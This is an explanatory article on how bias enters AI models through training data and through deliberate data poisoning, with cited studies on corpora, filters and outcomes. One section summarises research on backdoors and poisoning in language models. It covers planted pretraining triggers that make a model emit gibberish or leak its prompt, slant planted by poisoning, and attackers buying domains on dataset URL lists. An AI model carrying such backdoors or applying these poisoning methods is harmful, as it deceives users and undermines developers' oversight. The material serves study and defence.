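# Bias from training data and deliberate data poisoning in AI models

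## What bias and poisoning mean in a trained model

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as chatbots, image generators and face-recognition systems, get most of their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by programmers. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Faults in the examples can become faults in the model. Some of these faults are accidental, such as when the collection holds more about some people than about others, or records a world that was already unequal. People introduce others deliberately, a practice that security researchers call data poisoning.

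Research on bias and poisoning developed in separate fields. Researchers who study algorithmic bias mostly examine whether a system treats people fairly. Poisoning belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), expressly excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker. Both fields nonetheless rely on the familiar idea that a model reflects its training data.

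### How a model is made

Developers build a large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, from a training corpus, a huge body of text taken largely from the web. They collect and clean the text, then split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

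Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using far less data than pre-training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example answers. Next come preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers where one is better than the other, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Developers also use these stages to curb harmful output, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and in doing so they deliberately put values into the model.

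Most developers release no more than the finished model, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage, which developers call midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. A third stage used another 50 or 100 billion to train the model to handle long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, these three stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Midtraining has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically smaller than the first and larger than the second.

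Developers' choices shape even the training corpus. The Olmo team built its pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, and gave extra weight to text it rated higher in quality. A model trained on that mix reflects the team's selection as well as the internet.

Simpler systems, such as programs that classify faces or score loan applications, are often trained in a single stage on labeled examples. Much of the early evidence on both bias and poisoning comes from such systems.

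### Three senses of bias

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" to mean any deviation from a standard, an older and more neutral sense than the everyday one, which implies criticism. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and a system can deviate from one while meeting another. Three senses of the word matter for trained models, and people easily confuse them.

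Statistical bias is error that runs in one direction and so does not average out. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car that is meant for the whole United States but has learned only from driving in Pittsburgh. It will have picked up local customs, so elsewhere it will misjudge other drivers in a consistent way. Measured against Pittsburgh traffic, the same car may have no statistical bias. The car can be biased in this sense without treating one group of people worse than another or favouring anybody's interests.

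Bias can also mean unequal treatment of groups, which can occur without any statistical error. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children in online school to virtual classrooms in alphabetical order in the 2020/2021 school year. The boards could not hire teachers fast enough, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Children whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. There was no statistical error, because the rule made no estimates and the list of names was accurate. Treatment is unequal only when some people get a benefit that others do not. Stinson also recalls an exam hall of about 80 students with surnames in Z, all but one of them Asian. That sorting by race was equally accidental, but it disadvantaged no one because the hall had the same desks and lighting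 as the others.

The remaining sense is slant, a systematic lean in a model's answers for or against a party, country, product or view. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that researchers planted text in a pretraining corpus that favoured one side of a comparison, such as one product over its rival. The resulting models preferred that side even on questions that were not in the planted text. If two products are equally good, a chatbot that always recommends the first treats all groups of users alike, and there is no better product for it to overlook. It is still slanted, which is unfair to the maker of the second product.

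The senses can conflict. Danks and London consider an algorithm that will help allocate healthcare. If the existing distribution of care is unjust, the algorithm's designers might deliberately train it on data that depart from the facts, so that it does not perpetuate the injustice. They would be introducing bias of the first kind to remove bias of the second kind.

### Poisoning and its two aims

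Vassilev and colleagues describe data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". Deliberately deleting samples also counts. Their taxonomy distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers directly with the model's parameters, and distinguishes both from attacks on a finished model through user input. The word "adversary" is essential to the definition because developers also routinely add, alter and discard data to change how a model behaves, as in the healthcare example, and nobody calls that an attack.

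Some poisoners only want to wreck a system. For models that people consult, two other aims matter more. One is to give the model a general slant that shows in ordinary use. For example, in the product experiment, which *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* calls belief manipulation, any user who asked about the comparison could receive the slanted answer.

The other aim is a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. The attackers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed their labels to a class of the attackers' choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned any picture with the patch to it, whatever else the picture showed.

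Language models can acquire backdoors in much the same way, with a string of characters in place of the patch. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that planted two backdoors in the pretraining data of a small Olmo model. One was meant to make the model produce gibberish when triggered, and the other to make it reveal the contents of its prompt. The trigger for the second was a rare Japanese punctuation mark repeated ten times. Both backdoors worked. Without the trigger, the poisoned model behaved much like the clean one, which makes a backdoor hard to notice for a tester who does not know the trigger.

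An attacker can combine the two aims. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors whose hidden behaviour is a slant, planted by an attacker who controls the training process. In some of these attacks, the trigger is a set of special tokens added to a request. In others, nothing is added, so the trigger has to be something already in the request. The two aims then become harder to tell apart. If the trigger were a well-known politician's name, thousands of people would set it off every day without meaning to, and they would see only slanted answers.

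Who can poison a model depends on the training stage. An outsider can reach pretraining by putting text on the web, whereas poisoning a later stage takes access to the developer's pipeline, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out. The outsider may not even have to wait for a crawler to find a new page, because some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy domains on such a list and replace their content. They add that developers sometimes gather post-training data from large numbers of people, so outsiders can sometimes reach the later stages too, although a paid annotator is easier to identify than someone who posts anonymously on the web.

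### Tay

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay updated itself from its conversations with users, and the case involved neither a corpus nor a secret trigger. Within a day it was posting abuse, and Microsoft took it down. PCWorld reported that Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but did not explain how the attack worked. Many observers believed that users had exploited a "repeat after me" function, and that Tay absorbed the phrases into its vocabulary as well as repeating them.

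Because of this uncertainty, Tay may not count as a case of poisoning. People poisoned it if their phrases changed what it later wrote unprompted, but if it only repeated what they dictated, they manipulated its output without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as the first real-world example of a poisoning attack. They group it with campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal, where attackers also targeted a system already in public use and relied on it to keep learning. Someone who wants to poison a model's pretraining has to place the text before training begins, without feedback from a live system.

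### Three claims in one metaphor

To call a model a mirror of its data, the mirror premise, is to make at least three claims at once, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. What a model does depends on its data.
2. A model reproduces the proportions in its data.
3. All of a model's bias comes from its data.

Hardly anyone disputes the first. Every successful poisoning experiment confirms it, since the planted data change the behaviour.

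The second claim is much more specific. If 80 per cent of the nurses in a corpus are women, about 80 per cent of the nurses in the model's stories should be women, and a model that made it 95 or 60 would refute this claim but not the first. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) say something close to this in *The Technology of Outrage* when they write that learning algorithms produce a model that "reflects the relevant statistics of the training data". Backdoors show why the word "relevant" matters. Gibberish may make up a tiny share of the corpus, but nearly all of the text that follows the trigger is gibberish, and so is most of what a successfully poisoned model writes there. The model's output after the trigger matches the proportions in that context quite closely, even though it is far from the proportions in the corpus overall.

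The third claim usually comes up in arguments about blame. In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, responded that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the tool had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system would make everyone look African if it learned from a dataset from Senegal. Taken literally, his statement means only that skewed data are enough to produce a biased system. Stinson reads it as expressing a stronger view, popular among AI researchers, that the blame lies with data or with people and never with the algorithm.

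Stinson answers with the example of the Toronto schools, where the boards would have had to give the children new surnames to repair the dataset. Bias can also enter through the choice of problem, the design of the algorithm, and the building and use of the model. Bridewell and colleagues give an example that involves no people. If the true relation between two quantities is *y* = *x*², but the designer chooses a model of the form *y* = *Ax* + *B*, which can only represent straight lines, the model will be systematically wrong however many accurate data points it receives. They call this inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into a learning method, and no method can learn without some. The third claim is therefore false as a universal statement, at least for bias in the statistical sense. How much of the slant and unequal treatment in actual models comes from outside the data is a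 separate, empirical question.

### The same route, a different cause

Accidental bias and poisoning can enter a model in the same way. Suppose someone had assembled the collection of mostly white faces to make the sharpening tool fail on Black people. The files and the tool would be the same, and the difference would be who caused the skew and why.

Stinson distinguishes where in a system a bias is located from who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Disputes about bias tend to conflate these two questions, but answering the first does not settle the second. Between deliberate saboteurs and people who collect data blamelessly, Stinson places those who knowingly take an unreasonable risk and those who fail to see a risk they should have seen. Here, "accidental" means that nobody set out to produce the bias, though someone may still be considerably at fault.

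An attacker can use this overlap to pass off poisoning as accidental bias. Scientific American's *When AI Misjudgment Is Not an Accident*, an opinion piece that cites no real case, describes attackers who train a system on data they know to be skewed, or release such data as bait for a competitor. They could plausibly deny malicious intent, because the same skew is common in data collected innocently. The piece also suggests that motive may not matter, since any bias is a structural flaw. That seems right for a person the system turns down. Motive still matters in practice to the developer, because an attacker who learns of a check can write the next batch of text to pass it, while a photo collection that is lopsided by accident stays the same when someone starts checking for it.

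## How training data becomes skewed without anyone intending harm

A training corpus results from many small decisions, and few of the people who make them are trying to favour one group over another. Somebody writes a web page or a hospital files a bill, and a developer later decides which of these records to collect, what to measure in them and which to throw away. Skew can enter at any of these steps, and the right repair depends on where it entered.

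### Who writes, and in which languages

English is the most common language on the web, but the size of its lead depends on the counting method. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0 per cent. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts pages instead of sites and puts English at 20 per cent, just ahead of Chinese at 19. On the most visited sites, Chinese drops below 3 per cent of pages and Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, drops to 0.75 per cent.

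Most open corpora draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a non-profit, which acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Even within English, a few countries supply most of the text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), an English corpus built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3 per cent were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 per cent, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where text comes from, since a Nigerian newspaper may well rent space in a foreign data centre, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

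*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), a more recent audit, covers many languages. It used web addresses to try to identify the regions of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open collections. This worked for only about a quarter of the documents, because an address ending in .com reveals little about region. Of those, 1.33 billion were in British English and 546 were in Chichewa from Malawi.

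Small collections also tend to come from very few sources. In 34 per cent of the language-region pairs that Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed, a single website supplied more than half of the documents. A model may therefore learn a region's language from one news portal. Crawling the web again would mostly collect more text from that portal. To fill the gap, someone has to find or commission text from people who publish little online.

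### Accurate records of an unfair world

Sometimes data misrepresent the world because too much is missing. Earlier versions of Al Ghussin and colleagues' analysis used a sample with only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean appeared to have almost no coverage of any of the cultural topics they checked. Counting the full collection closed this gap.

Other data accurately describe an unjust world. Suppose a bank's loan officers spent twenty years refusing Black applicants on terms they accepted from white ones, and the bank's files record every refusal correctly. A model that learns to predict the officers' decisions will recommend refusing the same kind of applicant, and training it on another twenty years of such files would only make its predictions more confident. The bank has to change what the model predicts or deliberately depart from the record, as the designers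 did in Danks and London's healthcare example. Repayment would be a better target than approval, but switching to it may be hard because the bank has no repayment history for people it turned away.

The same data can be accurate for one use and skewed for another. Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned particular ethnic groups. Of these words, 73.2 per cent were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent near "Arab". The corpus may accurately record what people wrote online, but it does not accurately describe Arab people. More web text would probably show a similar gap, but different sources might not. The gap was 4.5 percentage points in the corpus's New York Times articles, and there was none in its Al Jazeera articles. But choosing sources to balance one comparison does not balance the others, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that selection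 alone could control many biases at once.

### Choosing what to measure

Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they measure something close to it. The best-documented failure of this approach comes from American healthcare. Many health systems there run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most.

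*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the inputs, scores and outcomes of one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

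To test for bias, the researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. If *R* is the score and *Y* is an outcome, the algorithm is unbiased with respect to *Y* when:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white]

Black and white patients with equal scores should have the same outcome on average. This was nearly true for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But their health differed: at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

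Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, even though everyone in the sample had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients had more trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and that distrust of doctors, or discrimination by them, also reduced the care Black patients received. The bills correctly recorded the care patients received, but the programme needed a measure of how much care they required.

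The researchers then simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th-percentile threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the algorithm automatically identified rose from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent.

More data of the same kind would not have removed the bias. It would have made the predictions of cost more accurate, but even a perfect prediction would give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient, because the Black patient will cost less. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients, about seventy times as many as the hospital's, and confirmed the bias.

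A different target did help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This is well short of 46.5 per cent, but the simulation used patients' actual health, which no algorithm can have in advance. The new target was less useful to anyone mainly interested in saving money, since the highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, down from 16.5. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent, as HealthExec reported.

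Human review had a much smaller effect. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2 per cent of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random.

### What human labels add

Developers usually have to ask people to judge qualities such as "toxic" or "appropriate", and those people may not agree. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied how corpora represent African American English, a variety with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. They recruited three native speakers with training in linguistics to judge texts from C4. The three mostly agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text, with a kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On whether a text reinforced stereotypes, kappa was −0.02. If a developer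 combined such answers into one label per text, the dataset would hide the disagreement, and a model would learn only the opinion recorded in the label.

Prejudice can affect labels too. Deas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people disproportionately labelled African American English as toxic. Such labels misdescribe the text, so in principle better data would correct them. More labels from people with the same prejudice would only make the error more consistent, so the developer needs to use different annotators or tell annotators how to treat dialect.

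Language models increasingly do the work of annotators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, asked master's students to rate the educational value of 100 web documents from 0 to 5, using the same criteria as a Llama model whose scores are used to train filters. The students' ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller. Still, a filter trained on the model's ratings will reproduce its higher scores.

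### How filters decide which text stays

Most of the text in a raw web crawl is filtered out before training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied standard filters to a sample of Common Crawl. Rules for language, repetition and similar features left 13 per cent of the tokens. Removing duplicates and filtering further for quality left 2.1 per cent. When so little text is kept, the rules for choosing it matter at least as much as what people wrote.

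A blocklist is the simplest such rule. The makers of C4 discarded any document that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. This reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. Because the rule ignores context, it can discard a page of medical advice for the same word as a page of pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents by topic and found that only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics, and some with same-sex marriage.

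The blocklist also removed 42 per cent of the documents that Dodge and colleagues classified as African American English and 32 per cent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those classified as White-aligned English. These figures are less reliable than they look, because they come from a dialect classifier that was trained on tweets and does poorly on web pages. When annotators working with Deas and colleagues checked documents that the same program had labelled African American English, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and in only 23 per cent of those labelled with the highest confidence. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The direction of the effect still seems right, because a separate tool that detects grammatical constructions, such as "he be driving", showed that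 the blocklist made every one of them rarer.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists, but developers still use this one. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first language model for phones, reports filtering with the German and English versions of the list. This filter is milder because it removes a text only when the proportion of listed words passes a threshold.

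One type of quality classifier compares each document with a reference collection. The developer trains a small model on thousands of approved documents, perhaps from Wikipedia, and random web pages so that it learns to tell the two apart. The model then scores every page in the crawl by how closely it resembles the approved documents, and the developer discards pages below a cut-off. For another type, a large language model rates a sample of pages for educational value. A much smaller model learns to imitate those ratings, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much.

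Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much such scores depend on style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and ran three educational classifiers on both versions. All three gave the rewritten documents higher average scores. Depending on the classifier, between 5 and 7 per cent of the documents originally below the usual cut-off passed it after rewriting. The rewriting may also have changed some of the content, but a person who knows a subject and writes about it informally is at a disadvantage.

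Automatic filters can remove some groups' writing more often than others'. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White Mainstream English. The dialect made up about 0.03 per cent of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, its subset of educational pages, though both estimates came from the same unreliable program. Quality filters that use Wikipedia and popular Reddit links as their reference tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

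Filters differ in which groups they remove most from training data, so replacing one filter with another may only change who is missing. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how often seven filters removed mentions of well-known people from samples of Common Crawl. The blocklist used for C4 removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. A classifier that compared pages with popular Reddit links removed 33.1 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 44.6 per cent of those of Western men. This classifier was also a poor safety measure, because it left in place 69 per cent of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

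Current developers rely heavily on this kind of scoring. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose makers ranked documents by suitability for school teaching, then kept the top half in one phase of training and the top 35 per cent in the next. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends English classifiers to other languages and keeps the top 10 per cent of documents in each. This keeps some text from every language, but selects it by a standard of quality first learned from English pages. Outsiders can rarely examine such choices. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release the filters they used.

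Collecting more pages does not solve the problem, since the same filter will remove the same kinds of page from the new batch, but dropping the filter might. Mohri and colleagues found that sufficiently large models, trained for long enough on an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl, predicted text better than models trained on any of five filtered versions. Their experiments were small, and they estimate that the full crawl would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations before no filter became the best choice. By their rule of thumb for estimating computation, that is roughly one pass through the crawl for a model with 700 trillion parameters. The results leave open whether the unfiltered models treated groups more fairly. For now, filtering saves developers a great deal of computation, which gives them a strong reason to keep doing it.

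### Text written by machines

Web corpora contained machine-written text well before chatbots. Google Patents, which automatically translates foreign patents into English, contributed more to the C4 corpus than any other website. Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, although some applicants may have supplied their own translations. Many older patents had also been converted from scanned pages by software that misspells some words and misses others.

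In a small language, machine-generated text can crowd out human writing. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 83 language-region pairs in which every document came from a single website, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation. A model trained on such a collection learns a translation program's version of the language. The same can happen to a dialect. In a study by Deas and colleagues, annotators judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts in which they recognised features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be by a human. The researchers also found companies imitating the dialect in their advertising. A simple count of documents would treat all of this text as representing the language or dialect.

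Earlier models shape a new corpus in two ways: they write some of its text, and they produce the ratings used to decide which text stays. A new crawl may well contain a larger share of machine-written text than the last one, so adding it could worsen the skew unless the developer knows where each document came from.

In the table, "more data" means more data gathered in the same way.

| Step | What goes wrong | Example | Would more data fix it? |
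|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Some languages and regions supply far more text than others | 1.33 billion documents in British English, 546 in Chichewa from Malawi | Rarely; it takes text from people who publish little online |
| Recording decisions | Accurate files preserve unfair treatment | A bank's correct record of discriminatory refusals | No; change the target or deliberately adjust the data |
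| Choosing a measure | The stand-in differs from the real aim, and more so for one group | Medical cost in place of medical need | No; predict something closer to need |
| Labelling | Labels carry prejudice or hide disagreement | Annotators marking African American English as toxic | No; use different annotators or better instructions |
| Filtering | A rule removes some people's text more often | C4's blocklist and pages about same-sex marriage | No; change or drop the filter |
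| Reusing machine text | Imitations stand in for human writing | Languages represented by one machine-translated website | No, and it may add more imitations; check provenance |

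## How patterns in the data become tendencies in the model

A skewed corpus can produce a skewed model, depending on what training rewards. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, so a base model tends to learn the text's imbalances along with its grammar.

### The training objective

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to lower a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the corpus. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it when predicting it. The penalty is zero if the model was certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

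Suppose the same context occurs many times, and *p*(*x*) is the share of those occurrences in which token *x* comes next. If the model gives *x* a probability of *q*(*x*), its average loss in that context is:

*L*(*q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*)

A little algebra splits this into two parts:

*L*(*q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)]

The sum before the plus sign depends only on the data, so no model can reduce it. The sum after it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only if *q*(*x*) equals *p*(*x*) for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

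Take a corpus in which "she" follows "nurse" 900 times and "he" follows it 100 times, and ignore all other words. If *q* is the model's probability for "she", the average loss is:

*L*(*q*) = −0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this curve is −0.9/*q* + 0.1/(1 − *q*), which is zero at *q* = 0.9, where the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.325 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A model that gave the two pronouns equal probability would have a loss of 0.693, and one that gave "she" a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 0.470, so ignoring the stereotype and exaggerating it both raise the loss. The minimum would be in the same place whether or not the 900-to-100 split was fair, matched the real workforce, or came from sentences somebody had planted.

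Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained only on English text from 1700 to 1913. They took descriptions of 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia's timelines and measured the "surprisingness" of each, which is the model's total loss on the description divided by the description's length. Surprisingness rose for events after 1913, whereas for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed comparatively flat across the centuries.

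The argument is limited because it describes the lowest possible loss, which a real model only approaches. It also applies to each context separately, so after "the nurse stroked his beard and said that", a good model should favour "he", whatever usually follows "nurse". Most passages longer than a few words occur only once in a corpus, so there is no frequency to match. The model has to predict from similar passages, and what counts as similar depends on both its design and the data. The argument covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which use this loss, but not preference tuning, which uses a different one.

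### Associations in word vectors

Some of the best-known evidence that models absorb human associations predates chatbots. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program computes each word's vector from the words that appear near it in a corpus, so words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains that the researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure people's biases by their reaction times.

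Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test, needs four sets of words. Two are targets, such as "programmer" and "engineer" against "nurse" and "teacher". The other two are attributes, such as "he" and "man" (set *A*) against "she" and "woman" (set *B*). Each target word *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive score means the word is closer to the male set. The researchers then compared the scores of the two target sets. They used a permutation test, which *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) also describes, to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. The test randomly reshuffles the target words between the two sets and records how often the resulting difference is as large as the real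 one.

The word vectors came from a corpus of 840 billion words, according to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019). European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) later supported this result with larger lists of attribute words. The researchers concluded that text corpora contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", as quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019).

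"Accurate" here means accurate about people. Caliskan and colleagues compared the vectors with the results of psychological tests and, for occupations, with US labour statistics. They did not compare them with counts from the corpus, so their work shows that prejudices pass from text into vectors but not whether their strength changes. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) later presented a method for tracing such biases to their sources.

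### Age and gender, online and in ChatGPT

Age is a better test than occupation of whether a model reflects the world or distorts it. Most nurses are women, so a model that associates nursing with women may be reflecting a real difference. But US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, so a model that consistently portrays working women as younger than working men did not get that pattern from the actual workforce.

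*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in every source. The gap also appeared in the recorded ages of celebrities, so it was not only a matter of how viewers perceived age. Female celebrities were 6.5 years younger than male celebrities on IMDb and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. The researchers also matched Google images of 867 occupations to census data and found that the images sometimes reversed the real age gap. In the production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but men looked older in the images.

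They found a similar pattern in text. For 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", they measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an open OpenAI model, associated each one with men rather than women and with older rather than younger people. The two associations had a correlation of 0.87, and eight other language models showed the same pattern. Both associations come from the model, so the correlation measures how closely the model links maleness with age, not how closely the model matches its training data.

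To see whether the pattern reached finished products, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés in June 2024. They requested 20 résumés in each of 54 occupations for each of 16 women's names and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and scores rose with age slightly faster for men than for women, by about 0.04 points per year. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

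ChatGPT's résumés are thus closer to online media than to the census, as one would expect of a model that learned from such media. But the researchers did not change any training data, and outsiders cannot inspect what GPT-4o mini learned from. Post-training could also have widened or narrowed the gap.

### Political content in six datasets

Open models allow a closer comparison because researchers can examine their training data as well as their answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, since revised) studies three models whose training data do not overlap: Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). Four of the six datasets it examines come from pretraining or midtraining, and two come from Olmo 3's post-training.

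The researchers randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, Olmo's pretraining corpus, and 200,000 from each of the other datasets except the preference-tuning data, which they processed in full. They excluded code and mathematics collections and any documents not in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. When one model labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's label.

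| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Preference tuning, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

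These ratios are more likely to be too low than too high, because the classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning text than of right-leaning text. On 2,923 American news articles labelled by people, it found 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. If those rates held for Dolmino 3, the ratio of 1.66 should be multiplied by 0.75/0.59, which gives about 2.1. On 145 documents from Olmo's own training data, the classifier found 81 per cent of the left-leaning ones and 89 per cent of the right-leaning ones, which would give a corrected ratio of about 1.8.

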